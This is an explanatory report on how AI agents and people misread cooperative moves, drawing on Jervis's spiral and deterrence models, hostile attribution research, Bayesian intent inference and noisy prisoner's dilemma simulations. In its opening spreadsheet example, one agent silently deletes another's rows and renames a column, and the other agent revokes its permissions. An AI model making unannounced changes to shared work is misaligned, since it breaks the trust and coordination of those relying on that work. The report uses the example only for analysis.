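# Misreading of cooperative signals between AI agents, and between AI agents and people

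## What it means to misread a cooperative move

A cooperative move is an act that benefits another party, or a goal the two parties share, and requires the one who makes it to give something up or take a risk. The other party sees the act but not the intent behind it, and can misjudge that intent. People and governments have always made this mistake, and LLM agents can now make it too. These are systems in which a large language model chooses actions over many steps, in a game or with real tools such as a code editor.

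Suppose two such agents keep a shared spreadsheet of suppliers. One notices that forty entries appear twice, so it merges them and renames a column to make the headings match, intending to save the other some work. The other agent returns to find that rows it entered an hour ago are gone and that its script fails because it uses the column's old name. Nothing in the file explains the changes, so it restores the old version and removes the first agent's permission to edit. The first agent now has to interpret being locked out after trying to help.

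The agent that lost its rows could misread the edit in several ways. It could take the edit for sabotage, and so read help as hostility. It could read the help as indifference, taking the edit for a routine clean-up that had nothing to do with it. This would not start a conflict, but the agent would not return the favour. Or it could see that the edit was useful but suspect a trick to win its goodwill before a request for wider access.

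Diplomatic history has examples of each, many of them from the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (2017) first appeared in 1976. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) wrote that states tend to find threatening motives in acts that a disinterested observer would call at least partly cooperative. He gave the example of how John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, viewed Soviet arms cuts in the mid-1950s. American statesmen were indifferent to the Austrian State Treaty of 1955, drawing few inferences from the Soviet Union's willingness to sign it. Cooperative acts often lack drama, and observers can treat them as non-events. As for tricks, Jervis cites a historian's view that Disraeli's cabinet would have stopped fearing Russia if it could have read the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But Jervis points out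 that if the British could read the telegrams, the Russians could use them to deceive, so the telegrams would have proved nothing.

A related error is to mistake an indifferent act for a hostile one. If the first agent had run a clean-up script over every file in the folder without considering anyone else, the second agent might still have seen an attack. The second agent would not have misread a cooperative move, but the same lockout would have followed.

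In all these cases, the observer may also attribute behaviour to a party's motives when its situation was the cause. The tidying agent, for example, may have been following an instruction to remove duplicates before noon. Jervis separates mistakes about a party's motives from mistakes about the situation it faced, and remarks that decision-makers who meet unwelcome behaviour usually conclude that they misjudged the motives.

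### The prisoner's dilemma and two kinds of error

Much of the research on such mistakes uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Defection is the non-cooperative choice. With the usual payoffs, the points are as follows, the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
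| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting scores 5 points rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore always the higher-scoring choice, but two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. A player who cares only about these points also has no reason to work out the other's intentions, because no belief about them would change the choice.

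Repetition changes that, since each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. Players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation, so they do best together by cooperating throughout. Whether one of them should cooperate now depends on its partner. Over the next ten rounds of a long game, if the partner cooperates until the player defects and then defects for good, steady cooperation earns 30 points and steady defection earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). If the partner always defects, steady cooperation earns nothing and steady defection earns 10. A player who mistakes the first kind of partner for the second and defects throughout therefore loses 16 points, while the opposite mistake loses 10. Misplaced trust is also easier to correct, because a player who cooperates once, sees the defection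 and switches loses only one point. A more forgiving partner or different payoffs would change these totals, but a wrong belief can lose a player many points in any version where the partner's future moves depend on the player's own.

Two kinds of accident can introduce wrong beliefs into the game. In an execution error, the actor means to do one thing but does another, as when an agent tries to add a row to a sheet and a faulty command deletes the sheet. Both parties see the deletion, and an actor that checks its work knows that it owes an explanation. In a perception error, the action goes through as meant but the observer sees something else, perhaps because it has opened an out-of-date copy without the new row. The actor believes that it cooperated, so it sees nothing to apologise for and takes any retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

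Observers are poor at allowing for accidents of either sort. Jervis wrote in his 1976 book that people see plans and conspiracies where there was coincidence or muddle, and that "like confusion, stupidity is rarely given its due" (passages collected by Domsalla in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*).

The spreadsheet case contains neither kind of error. The agent made the edit it meant to make, and the other saw that edit correctly but misunderstood its purpose. The same thing happened in 1973, when Leonid Brezhnev told Richard Nixon that the status quo in the Middle East was unacceptable. The Americans took this as a threat, but Jervis suggests that the Soviet side may well have thought it was meeting its obligation to consult them about a danger to peace. "Misreading" here covers any wrong conclusion about the intent behind an act, whether or not an accident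 produced it.

### Hostile attribution bias in people

Psychologists call one form of misreading hostile attribution bias, the tendency to interpret other people's ambiguous or harmless behaviour as intentionally hostile. Around 1980, the developmental psychologist Kenneth Dodge and several other researchers noticed that some children saw hostile intent in ambiguous situations more often than others did. In *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025) describe the bias as a well-documented predictor of aggressive behaviour and conflict between people. They illustrate it with drivers who are cut off by another car. One driver shrugs it off as a careless mistake, while another sees aggression, tailgates the offender and turns a small incident into a dangerous one.

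The questionnaire in their title, the AIHQ, is among the most widely used measures of the bias. It consists of 15 short stories in which something unpleasant happens to the reader. Five of the events are accidental, five ambiguous and five intentional. *Randomized Clinical Trial with e-MotionalTraining® 1.0 for Social Cognition Rehabilitation in Schizophrenia* reproduces some of the stories. In an accidental one, someone bumps into you from behind while you are dancing at a club. In an ambiguous one, you walk past a group of teenagers at a mall and hear them start to laugh. In an intentional one, your neighbours are playing loud music.

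After each story, people write down why they think the other person did it. They then rate whether the person acted on purpose, from 1 ("definitely no") to 6 ("definitely yes"), and how angry they would be and how much they would blame the person, each from 1 to 5. Finally, they write how they would respond. *Retrieval of negative autobiographical memories is associated with hostile attributions* describes a version in which a rater scores the written explanation for hostility and the written response for aggression, each from 1 to 5. Separate scores are useful because people who assume hostile intent don't always respond aggressively, and some people respond aggressively to what they think was an accident. The scoring takes judgement, but trained raters mostly agree. In a sample of 85 adults with traumatic brain injury and 85 without, Lyu and colleagues report agreement between two raters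 of 0.80 for hostility and 0.73 for aggression, where 1 would be perfect.

A high score on the ambiguous stories shows a leaning rather than a mistake, because the teenagers' laughter is never explained and there is no right answer. Only the accidental stories come close to testing for error. A larger limitation for this report is that every story begins with a harm or a slight. A different questionnaire, used in *Is the association between childhood maltreatment and aggressive behavior mediated*, asks why someone bumped your arm and made you spill your coffee, and has people rate four possible motives. The person wanted to burn you, wanted to make you look bad in front of a customer, had their mind on a meeting, or did it by accident. None of these explanations involves trying to help. These instruments therefore measure how readily people see malice in indifference or accidents, but not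 how often they see it in kindness.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Research on war is more useful on that point, because governments make friendly gestures to rivals and misjudge the gestures rivals make to them. In his 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two accounts of how misjudgement leads to war. In the spiral model, two states could have settled their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, and the threats confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates its opponents' will to fight, and their attempts at compromise encourage the mistake.

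MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, gives the practical advice that follows from each model. Under the spiral model, conciliation is safer than punishment. One state punishes another, expecting better behavior, but the other becomes angry or frightened and acts more aggressively. The first state then concludes that its punishment was too mild and adds more. Under the deterrence model, the advice is to stand firm. The aggressor assumes that the other state made a concession out of fear, so it demands more. When the conceding state finally changes course and issues a warning, the aggressor does not believe it.

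In both accounts, a state misreads a conciliatory act. In a spiral, the frightened state may overlook the act or see it as a threat. In the deterrence account, the aggressor mistakes a fair offer for weakness and becomes bolder.

The choice between the two policies matters because the remedy for one problem aggravates the other. Threatening a frightened state gives it good reason for its fear, and making concessions to a determined aggressor may give it the means to take more. Jervis observes that supporters of the two models disagree less about theory than about what a particular state wants, which observers find hard to judge. He quotes Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who argued that America should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because it would need them if the Soviets were aggressive and would merely have wasted money if they were not.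 This argument omits the case in which the build-up itself alarms a state that had no plans to attack.

MIT OpenCourseWare lists conditions that favour firmness: the other side knows it has large aims beyond those it declares; it knows its claims are illegitimate; it is strong, and so likely to credit its own threats for any concession; or the thing it demands would increase its power to demand more. The other side's beliefs about its own claims matter because a state that sincerely thinks its claim is just will not read a concession as a sign of weakness, and may read a refusal as an insult. When intentions are uncertain, Jervis recommends that states look for policies that combine firmness with credible reassurance and do not fail disastrously if the guess is wrong. He concedes that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

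Jervis judges that, on balance, states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know they mean no harm assume that others know it too. When American troops moved towards the Yalu River during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that America was no threat to them. China intervened, and American leaders attributed this to unremitting hostility. Such cases are persuasive individually, but they do not show how often states make each mistake. Jervis himself says that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful dealings, and that little is known about how accurately states on good terms perceive each other.

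### When a conflict counts as a misreading

Two parties in an escalating conflict may have misunderstood each other, or they may understand each other and want incompatible things. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds on itself, which leaves the cause open. To attribute a conflict to misreading, one has to establish what the actor intended, what the observer believed the actor intended, and that the observer's response depended on that belief.

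The actor's intent is often the hardest to establish. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened step by step through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis judges that the exchange of threats mostly revealed a clash that already existed, although it looks like a spiral and misperceptions were common. Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred fighting to allowing it. Historians also disagree about what caused the Seven Years' War. One holds that nobody wanted it and that Britain and France accidentally inflated a trivial dispute, while another argues that control of North America was at stake from the start. Jervis warns that a state's intentions may be impossible to determine even with every record open.

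Evidence of what an observer believed can mislead, because leaders say things for effect and some form their views only after acting, to fit what they did. Beliefs also come in degrees. An observer who thought an attack was 90% likely has not necessarily reasoned badly if the other side turns out to be friendly. Judging a belief by how it turned out often gives a different result from judging it by how sensible it was given the information available.

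Testing whether a misreading changed an observer's response means asking whether the observer would have acted differently had it read the other correctly. Britain and France misjudged Hitler badly, yet Jervis argues that a correct view would have led them to fight sooner. Their error affected the timing and terms of the war but did not create the conflict. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, likewise treats identifying a misperception and assessing its causal effect as distinct problems.

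An agent that mistakes another for an opponent can make it one by responding with hostility. Once the second agent has locked the first one out, the first may begin to guard its own files. Jervis notes a similar effect among states, where the contest itself puts prestige at stake, so a state loses more by backing down than it would have at the outset. The test therefore has to apply to the first hostile response, before either side has new reasons to fight.

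Experiments with LLM agents remove some of these obstacles. A researcher who writes an agent's instructions knows what its task was, and can rerun the same episode with one fact changed to see whether the response changes. The researcher can be less certain about what the observing agent believed, because the explanation it writes may not describe what produced its action. Agents can also have a real conflict of interest in an experiment. When researchers give agents incompatible instructions in a shared codebase, the agents may misjudge each other's motives and still be right that they cannot all succeed.

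## How an agent infers intent from an ambiguous action

An observer can infer the motive behind an unwelcome act from what it already believed about the other party and how likely each possible motive was to produce that act. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, combines the two to give the belief a perfect reasoner would hold with the same information. Even a perfect reasoner will sometimes misread a cooperative move, and the formula can be used to work out when this will happen.

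### A defection that may have been an accident

Take a round of the prisoner's dilemma with execution errors. Beforehand, the observer gives probability p to the other player meaning to cooperate. This is its prior. An error turns an intended move into its opposite with probability ε. If the observer then sees a defection, either the player meant to cooperate and slipped, which has probability pε, or it meant to defect and did so, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − ε). The chance that the player meant to cooperate is the share of slips among all defections:

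pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε))

Suppose a player intends to cooperate with probability p = 0.90 and does the opposite of what it intends with probability ε = 0.05. In 1,000 rounds, it means to cooperate 900 times but defects by accident in 45 of them. It means to defect 100 times and does so in 95. The observer sees 140 defections, so the probability that any one was an accident is 45/140, or 0.32. An observer that was 90% sure the player meant to cooperate now thinks the defection was probably deliberate. If p = 0.97, the probability of an accident is 0.63, and the observer thinks the same defection was probably a mistake.

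The two explanations are equally likely when p = 1 − ε. Mahadew and Shock (2026) derive the same threshold in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* for the simulated agents described below. With one error in every 20 moves, an observer needs a prior above 0.95 to judge a single defection more likely accidental than deliberate. With one error in every five moves, a prior of 0.90 is more than enough, and the probability that the defection was an accident is 0.69. A drawback of more reliable systems is therefore that an observer needs more prior trust in an agent to recognise an accident.

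Further moves can clarify the player's intent. If that intent stays constant, each defection divides the odds of good intent by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 when ε = 0.05. The observer that began at 0.97 falls to 0.63 after one defection and to 0.08 after two. A cooperative move multiplies the odds by 19, canceling one defection. But an observer that retaliates at once may never see a cooperative move, because retaliation gives its partner a reason to defect.

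### How suspicion weakens a friendly gesture

The same rule applies to good news. Suppose that friendly parties make a certain gesture, such as sharing a file unasked, 95% of the time, and that hostile parties fake it with probability q. An observer that sees the gesture should believe that the other party is friendly with probability

0.95p / (0.95p + q(1 − p))

Suppose a suspicious observer starts with a belief of only p = 0.10 that the other party means well. If it thinks hostile parties rarely fake the gesture (q = 0.05), seeing the gesture raises that belief to 0.68. If it thinks they usually fake it (q = 0.80), the belief rises only to 0.12. At q = 0.95, the gesture doesn't change its belief, because friendly and hostile parties make it equally often.

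A suspicious observer may therefore discount a gesture twice, by starting with a low probability that the other party is friendly (p) and by assuming a high probability that a hostile party would make the same gesture (q). The czar's telegrams would have proved nothing to the British because a hostile czar would probably have sent them too. When hostile parties would lose too much by copying a gesture, its q is low, which is why such gestures can work where words do not.

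Repeating a weak gesture helps slowly. With q = 0.80, each one multiplies the odds of good intent by only 1.19, so the suspicious observer would need to see 13 to raise its belief above one half. This assumes that hostile parties decide separately each time whether to fake. If a party that fakes one gesture fakes them all, the other 12 add no evidence. Omitting the gesture has a larger effect, lowering the observer's belief from 0.10 to 0.03, because nearly everyone is expected to be polite.

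People show a similar pattern. Raihani and Bell (2017), in *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, recruited 3,229 people online, measured how prone they were to paranoid thoughts, and asked them to rate how far self-interest and a wish to harm had each motivated another player's decision about how to divide some money. Participants saw more harmful intent in unfair splits than in fair ones, and the more paranoid participants saw more of it in both. This fills part of the gap left by the questionnaires on hostile attribution, because some people suspected malice even behind a fair split, which is a benefit. It is unclear from the ratings whether these people expected more malice from the start or thought that malicious players often split fairly.

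### When the right explanation is missing

So far the observer has considered only friends and enemies. Most of what happens in a shared workspace has a duller cause, and leaving that cause out can do more harm than a bad prior. Suppose that an agent finds one of its edits reverted. It considers three motives and gives each a prior and a chance of leading to a revert:

| Motive | Prior | Chance of a revert | Belief after the revert | Belief if "indifferent" is left out |
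|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Indifferent | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.78 | – |
| Hostile | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Each value in the fourth column is the prior multiplied by the chance beside it, divided by the sum of the three products. The products are 0.01, 0.35 and 0.09, and their sum is 0.45. The agent concludes that the other party was probably just doing its own work. If the agent leaves out "indifferent" and rescales the remaining priors to two-thirds friendly and one-third hostile, the same revert makes hostility 90% likely.

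The evidence is the same in both columns, and hostility is nine times as likely as friendliness in each. But when indifference is left out, its probability is divided between the other two motives, and most of it goes to hostility. More evidence makes matters worse. After a second revert, the agent that leaves out indifference is 99% sure of hostility, while an agent that considers all three motives puts it at 32%.

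Roboticists have studied the same problem in machines that learn from people. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot's owner pushes the arm down because she wants cups kept close to the table, but the robot's list of things she might care about does not include height above the table. A standard learner assumes that something on its list explains the push, so it treats the push as evidence for whichever item fits best.

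Their remedy is to have the robot estimate both the person's goal and how closely her actions follow any goal on its list. If her push looks almost random under every goal, the robot's confidence falls and it learns little from the push. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when a wrong explanation happens to fit well. The reverted edit is such a case, because a hostile editor would revert an edit 90% of the time. An agent that checked only how well its best explanation fitted would find no problem. Since malice can explain almost any unwelcome event, the agent should also compare it with other explanations.

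Another approach uses a language model to widen the list of possible goals. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system in which the model proposes goals another agent might have and estimates how likely the observed actions would be under each one. The system then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. Its inferences depend on the model's suggestions, which may omit hostile motives. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) found that until the story mentioned a grudge, one model gave a wish to harm in at most 1% of its explanations of a whistleblower's conduct, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% for people.

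An agent can give every possible event some probability and still misread the intent behind an action. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) requires that an agent never rule out behaviour that can actually occur, which protects its forecasts of what others will do. An agent that assumes everyone is either a friend or an enemy can meet this requirement, since either might revert an edit, but it can still be wrong about why the edit was reverted.

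### When a belief is strong enough to act on

A belief about intent matters once it changes what the observer does. How strong it must be depends on the payoffs. In an assurance game, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player that cooperates alone does worst. The row player's points might be:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 2 | 1 |

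If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Cooperating is therefore better when p is greater than one half. A selfish player here needs to know what its partner will do, unlike in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Small differences in belief can produce opposite behaviour. If the partner's intent carries over to the next round, an observer who was 0.97 confident that the partner is cooperative drops to 0.63 after one apparent defection and keeps cooperating, while one who started at 0.90 drops to 0.32 and stops. The suspicious observer from the previous example starts to cooperate after a gesture that enemies rarely fake, which brings its belief to 0.68, but not after one they usually fake, which brings it to 0.12.

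The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If the player lost four points for cooperating alone, instead of earning none, it would cooperate only if p exceeded five-sixths. It could then correctly judge that its partner was probably friendly and still refuse to cooperate, so a refusal is weak evidence that an agent has misread its partner.

### A simulation of agents that infer intent

Mahadew and Shock tested whether inferring intent helps agents cooperate. Their players were small programs that used no language model and played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Noise flipped each intended move with a probability that ranged from 0 to 0.25.

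One study compared two agent designs. The simpler agent treats the moves it sees as the state of the game, so it can't represent the possibility that its partner meant to cooperate but slipped. The other agent treats those moves as noisy evidence of a hidden state, which is what each player intended, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Otherwise the two work alike. Both learn their partner's habits by counting how it responds in each situation, and both plan some rounds ahead. They choose plans by active inference, a method from neuroscience that scores moves by the information they are likely to yield as well as by their points.

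An agent that considers several rounds at once must decide how many defections to forgive. Suppose that it sees k defections in h rounds. On the cooperative account, its partner meant to cooperate throughout, which has prior probability p^h, and every defection was an accident. On the hostile account, with prior probability 1 − p^h, the partner meant to defect throughout and any cooperation was an accident. The agent forgives if the cooperative account is more likely:

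p^h ε^k (1 − ε)^(h − k) > (1 − p^h) (1 − ε)^k ε^(h − k)

Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the largest number of defections that the agent will excuse, which the authors call k*:

k* = ½ [h + ln(p^h / (1 − p^h)) / ln((1 − ε) / ε)], rounded down

The limit on how many defections the agent forgives starts at half the rounds. It rises if the partner is likely to stay cooperative for all h rounds and falls if the partner is unlikely to. With h = 1, the agent excuses a defection if p > 1 − ε, the tipping point found earlier. With h = 5, ε = 0.05 and p = 0.954, the formula gives 2.7, so the agent forgives up to two defections in five rounds.

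The hostile account is a crude simplification, because a partner that deliberately defected once in five rounds fits neither account. Mahadew and Shock checked a version that allows for such mixed sequences and concluded that the simplification makes no difference wherever cooperation survives. Their check needs repeating, however, because its table gives a k* of 1 in cases where their formula and main results give 2.

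Each pairing ran for 5,000 rounds with each of 30 random seeds. In self-play, where an agent meets a copy of itself, both designs cooperated almost perfectly without noise. At a noise level of ε = 0.05, the agents that inferred intent cooperated more. The two designs were about level near ε = 0.10. By ε = 0.15, cooperation between the agents that inferred intent had collapsed to 0.25, and they scored fewer points than the simpler agents, whose cooperation declined gradually. In the shorter runs used to choose settings, mutual cooperation at those three noise levels was 0.64, 0.57 and 0.46 for the simpler agents, and 0.82, 0.74 and 0.37 for the agents that inferred intent.

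Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, caused no such collapse. Agents that inferred intent did better against it than the simpler agents until heavy noise overwhelmed both. They learned the most from cooperating between about the 15th and 25th rounds, then settled into cooperating about 90% of the time at ε = 0.10. Their advantage was modest. In the tuning runs at that noise level, mutual cooperation was 0.63 for them and 0.57 for the simpler agents.

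Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a good score and switches after a bad one. Cooperation with it broke down at any noise level above zero, yet both designs kept scoring well because they had learned to exploit it. When an agent defects while win-stay lose-shift cooperates, the agent gets 5 points and win-stay lose-shift switches to defection. In the next round both defect for 1 point each, and win-stay lose-shift switches back to cooperation. The agent averages 3 points a round, as much as it would get from steady cooperation. The agents that inferred intent scored slightly less because they readily assumed good intent and so took longer to start exploiting their partner. Little of this breakdown comes from misreading, since the agents understood their partner well enough to exploit it.

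### Why mutual inference collapses

Mahadew and Shock found that the agents' ability to tell accidents from hostility barely changed in the self-play collapse. At ε = 0.15, an always-cooperative partner would still produce a forgivable number of defections in 97% of five-round windows, and an always-hostile one in only 3%. Instead, the agents learned to expect that good intent was less likely to last. The table shows their beliefs after 500 rounds, starting from mutual cooperation, and applies this section's first formula to a single defection.

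| Error rate ε | Learned prior p | Chance that good intent lasts five rounds (p^5) | Chance that one defection was an accident | Observed mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Noise accounts for only some of the drop. At these error rates, two agents that always meant to cooperate would both do so in 90%, 81% and 72% of rounds. The rest comes from the agents' responses to each other. An accident makes one agent suspect its partner and defect on purpose. The partner correctly reads this defection as deliberate and retaliates. Both agents add these moves to their counts, which lowers the prior they bring to the next accident and makes another deliberate defection more likely. Only the first retaliation rests on a misreading. After that, each agent reads the other correctly,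 so better inference would not stop further retaliation.

At ε = 0.05 and 0.10, the learned prior stays just high enough for an agent to excuse a single defection after mutual cooperation. At 0.15, it is well below the 0.85 required. The observed cooperation rates closely track p^5, but three points are too few to establish the relationship.

The agents' initial beliefs affect the noise level at which cooperation collapses. At ε = 0.15, agents that initially expected reciprocity cooperated in 71% of rounds, close to the limit set by noise. Agents with no initial leaning cooperated in 26%, and those that initially expected defection cooperated in 14%. At ε = 0.05, however, the agents that expected defection cooperated slightly more than the others, so initial suspicion does not always reduce cooperation.

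Agents cooperated less when they updated their beliefs about their partner too often. In the tuning runs at ε = 0.05, agents that updated every 50 rounds cooperated 82% of the time, while those that updated every five rounds cooperated 16% of the time, because brief runs of bad luck changed their expectations before better evidence arrived. Valuing information increased cooperation, because it gives an agent unsure how its partner will respond after a conflict a reason to cooperate once and find out. With the value of information removed, neither design achieved more than 20% mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat, compared with about 70% at ε = 0.10 for the full version that inferred intent.

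Tit-for-tat never sets off the same collapse because it has no beliefs that could become wrong. It keeps answering cooperation with cooperation, however the agent has behaved before. The payoffs also matter, since Mahadew and Shock found little difference between the two designs and no sudden collapse in a Stag Hunt, an assurance game with each payoff one point higher than in the example above. They attribute this to the fact that an agent gains nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner. In that game, an agent still needs to predict its partner's next move, but it gains less from knowing whether the last defection was malicious.

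Agents that infer each other's motives can avoid the trap if they also consider what the other believes about them. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) simulated a player called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other does the same. If Alice refuses to help Bob without provocation, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish. If she refuses just after he has refused her, he also considers that she may be a reciprocator who no longer trusts him. Mahadew and Shock's agents cannot consider this second explanation, because they learn how a partner reacts but have no model of what it believes.

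In evolutionary contests with selfish and unconditionally generous players, reciprocators became the most common type in nine-round games as long as players made execution errors on fewer than about 30% of moves. Reciprocators tolerated fewer errors of perception. When players met only once but watched everyone else's games, selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explain that this happens because observers form different beliefs while each assumes that the others saw what it saw. These error rates are not directly comparable with Mahadew and Shock's, because the games differ and the outcome here is which type spreads, not how often a fixed pair cooperates.

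### What simulated agents can and cannot show

Simulations of this kind can show that a mechanism is possible. Mahadew and Shock's agents have no temper, no past grievances and no faulty reasoning, yet they end up defecting against partners that began by cooperating. The designers can also directly read every belief the agents hold.

The error rates may not carry over. The agents had only two possible moves, and only those that inferred intent knew the true value of ε. Some of their advantage may therefore come from that information. Mahadew and Shock argue that the ability to represent intent matters more, but they also note that a simpler agent given a prior reflecting the noise recovers much of the advantage. An agent in a shared codebase must estimate how often tools fail while also judging its partners, and an error in one estimate will distort the other.

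LLM agents may not revise their beliefs in this way. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs from evidence in their prompts. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open-weight models over several turns and found departures from rational updating that a model's final answer can conceal. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents* is more favourable, arguing that models behave approximately like Bayesian learners in repeated and stable settings. The setting is not stable when the partner is also learning and retaliating.

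*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides the closest test. Three open-weight models played repeated two-move games against opponents that followed a fixed strategy, and simple statistical probes were trained to recover each model's estimate of its opponent from its internal activity. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, updated its estimate by about the right amount in the early rounds and by too little later on. The models also used their estimates badly. In about 95% of games, playing the best reply to a model's recovered estimate would have earned more points than the model's actual play.

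An agent that updates too little late in a game might ignore an accident that would have set Mahadew and Shock's agents against each other, but it might also keep a suspicion from the opening rounds after its partner had given it good reason to drop it. Sobotka and colleagues found that an opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's internal activity, which suggests that an accident in the first round could be especially harmful.

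## How one mistaken retaliation becomes a lasting feud

Two players can feud without holding any beliefs about each other. Tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's last move, had a steadying effect on the simulated agents that inferred intent. But when two tit-for-tat players meet, one mistake can set off a long exchange of retaliation.

### The echo

Suppose that both players use tit-for-tat, and that in round 3 player A means to cooperate but defects by accident:

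| Round | A | B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects (slip) | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 4, B copies A's accidental defection while A copies B's cooperation from round 3. They switch moves every round after that, and each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A perception error has the same effect one round later. If B mistakes A's cooperation in round 3 for a defection, B defects in round 4 and A retaliates in round 5. Each player then has a record in which the other defected first.

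Only another error can end the alternation, and it may make matters worse. In each round, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both keep copying each other's defections, for 1 point a round, until the next error.

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that over a long game the average falls to 2.25 points, however rare the errors. The reason is that every move is a copy of the partner's previous move, which was a copy of the move before it, and so on back to round 1. If each move has a small chance ε of coming out reversed, the probability that a player cooperates in round n is

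½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^n

For any small ε above zero, this probability approaches one half as the game goes on. The two moves in a round trace back to different opening moves, so they are independent. All four outcomes of a round therefore become equally likely, and a player's average score approaches (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. With one error in every 100 moves, the expected score falls to 2.69 by round 34 and 2.38 by round 100. Rarer errors slow the decline, but the score still approaches 2.25.

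Either player could stop the feud by letting one defection pass. If A cooperated in round 5 instead of retaliating, it would get 3 points rather than 5, but in round 6 it would get 3 rather than 0. It is hard to know when to do this, because a partner that defects on purpose would also benefit from the leniency.

### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and after a defection it cooperates with probability g. A higher g ends feuds sooner but makes exploitation more rewarding, so the best g is the highest one that gives a partner no reason to defect.

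A partner that defects once gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − g, which costs it 3 points if it has gone back to cooperating. The defection doesn't pay as long as

3(1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3

A partner that always defects gets 5 points when the player forgives and 1 when it does not, an average of 1 + 4g. This is no better than the 3 points from steady cooperation when g ≤ 1/2. The limit of 1/3 is stricter, so generous tit-for-tat can forgive one defection in three. The calculation assumes that errors are rare and that the partner values later points as much as immediate ones. A partner that expects the game to end soon has more to gain from defecting.

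At this rate, an error leads to an average of two retaliatory defections before one of the players forgives a defection. With one error in every 100 moves, two copies of generous tit-for-tat average 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for plain tit-for-tat. The rule repairs execution and perception errors equally well because its response doesn't depend on why the defection happened.

Because generous tit-for-tat forgives defections whatever their cause, it can also be exploited. A program that always defects averages 2.33 points against it, compared with about 1 against plain tit-for-tat, while its victim's average falls from 1 to 0.67. If the player forgave half of all defections, a partner could cooperate most of the time and gain an average of half a point from each occasional defection.

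### Remembering who started it

Contrite tit-for-tat avoids such feuds by keeping track of which player defected without provocation. A player that knows it did so accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn. If its partner did so, the player defects until the partner cooperates again. A deliberate defector gains nothing from this, because a player following the rule holds back from retaliating only after its own mistaken defection.

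Win-stay lose-shift can also end a feud. It counts 5 or 3 points as a win and 1 or 0 as a loss. The table shows what happens when both players use the same rule, with A's move first, C for cooperation and D for defection. In the lower three rows, A cooperates in round 3 but B sees a defection and judges its own score by what it saw.

| Error in round 3 | Rule | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
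|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slips | Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| A slips | Contrite tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| A slips | Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| B misperceives A | Tit-for-tat | C, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| B misperceives A | Contrite tit-for-tat | C, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| B misperceives A | Win-stay lose-shift | C, C | C, D | D, D | C, C |

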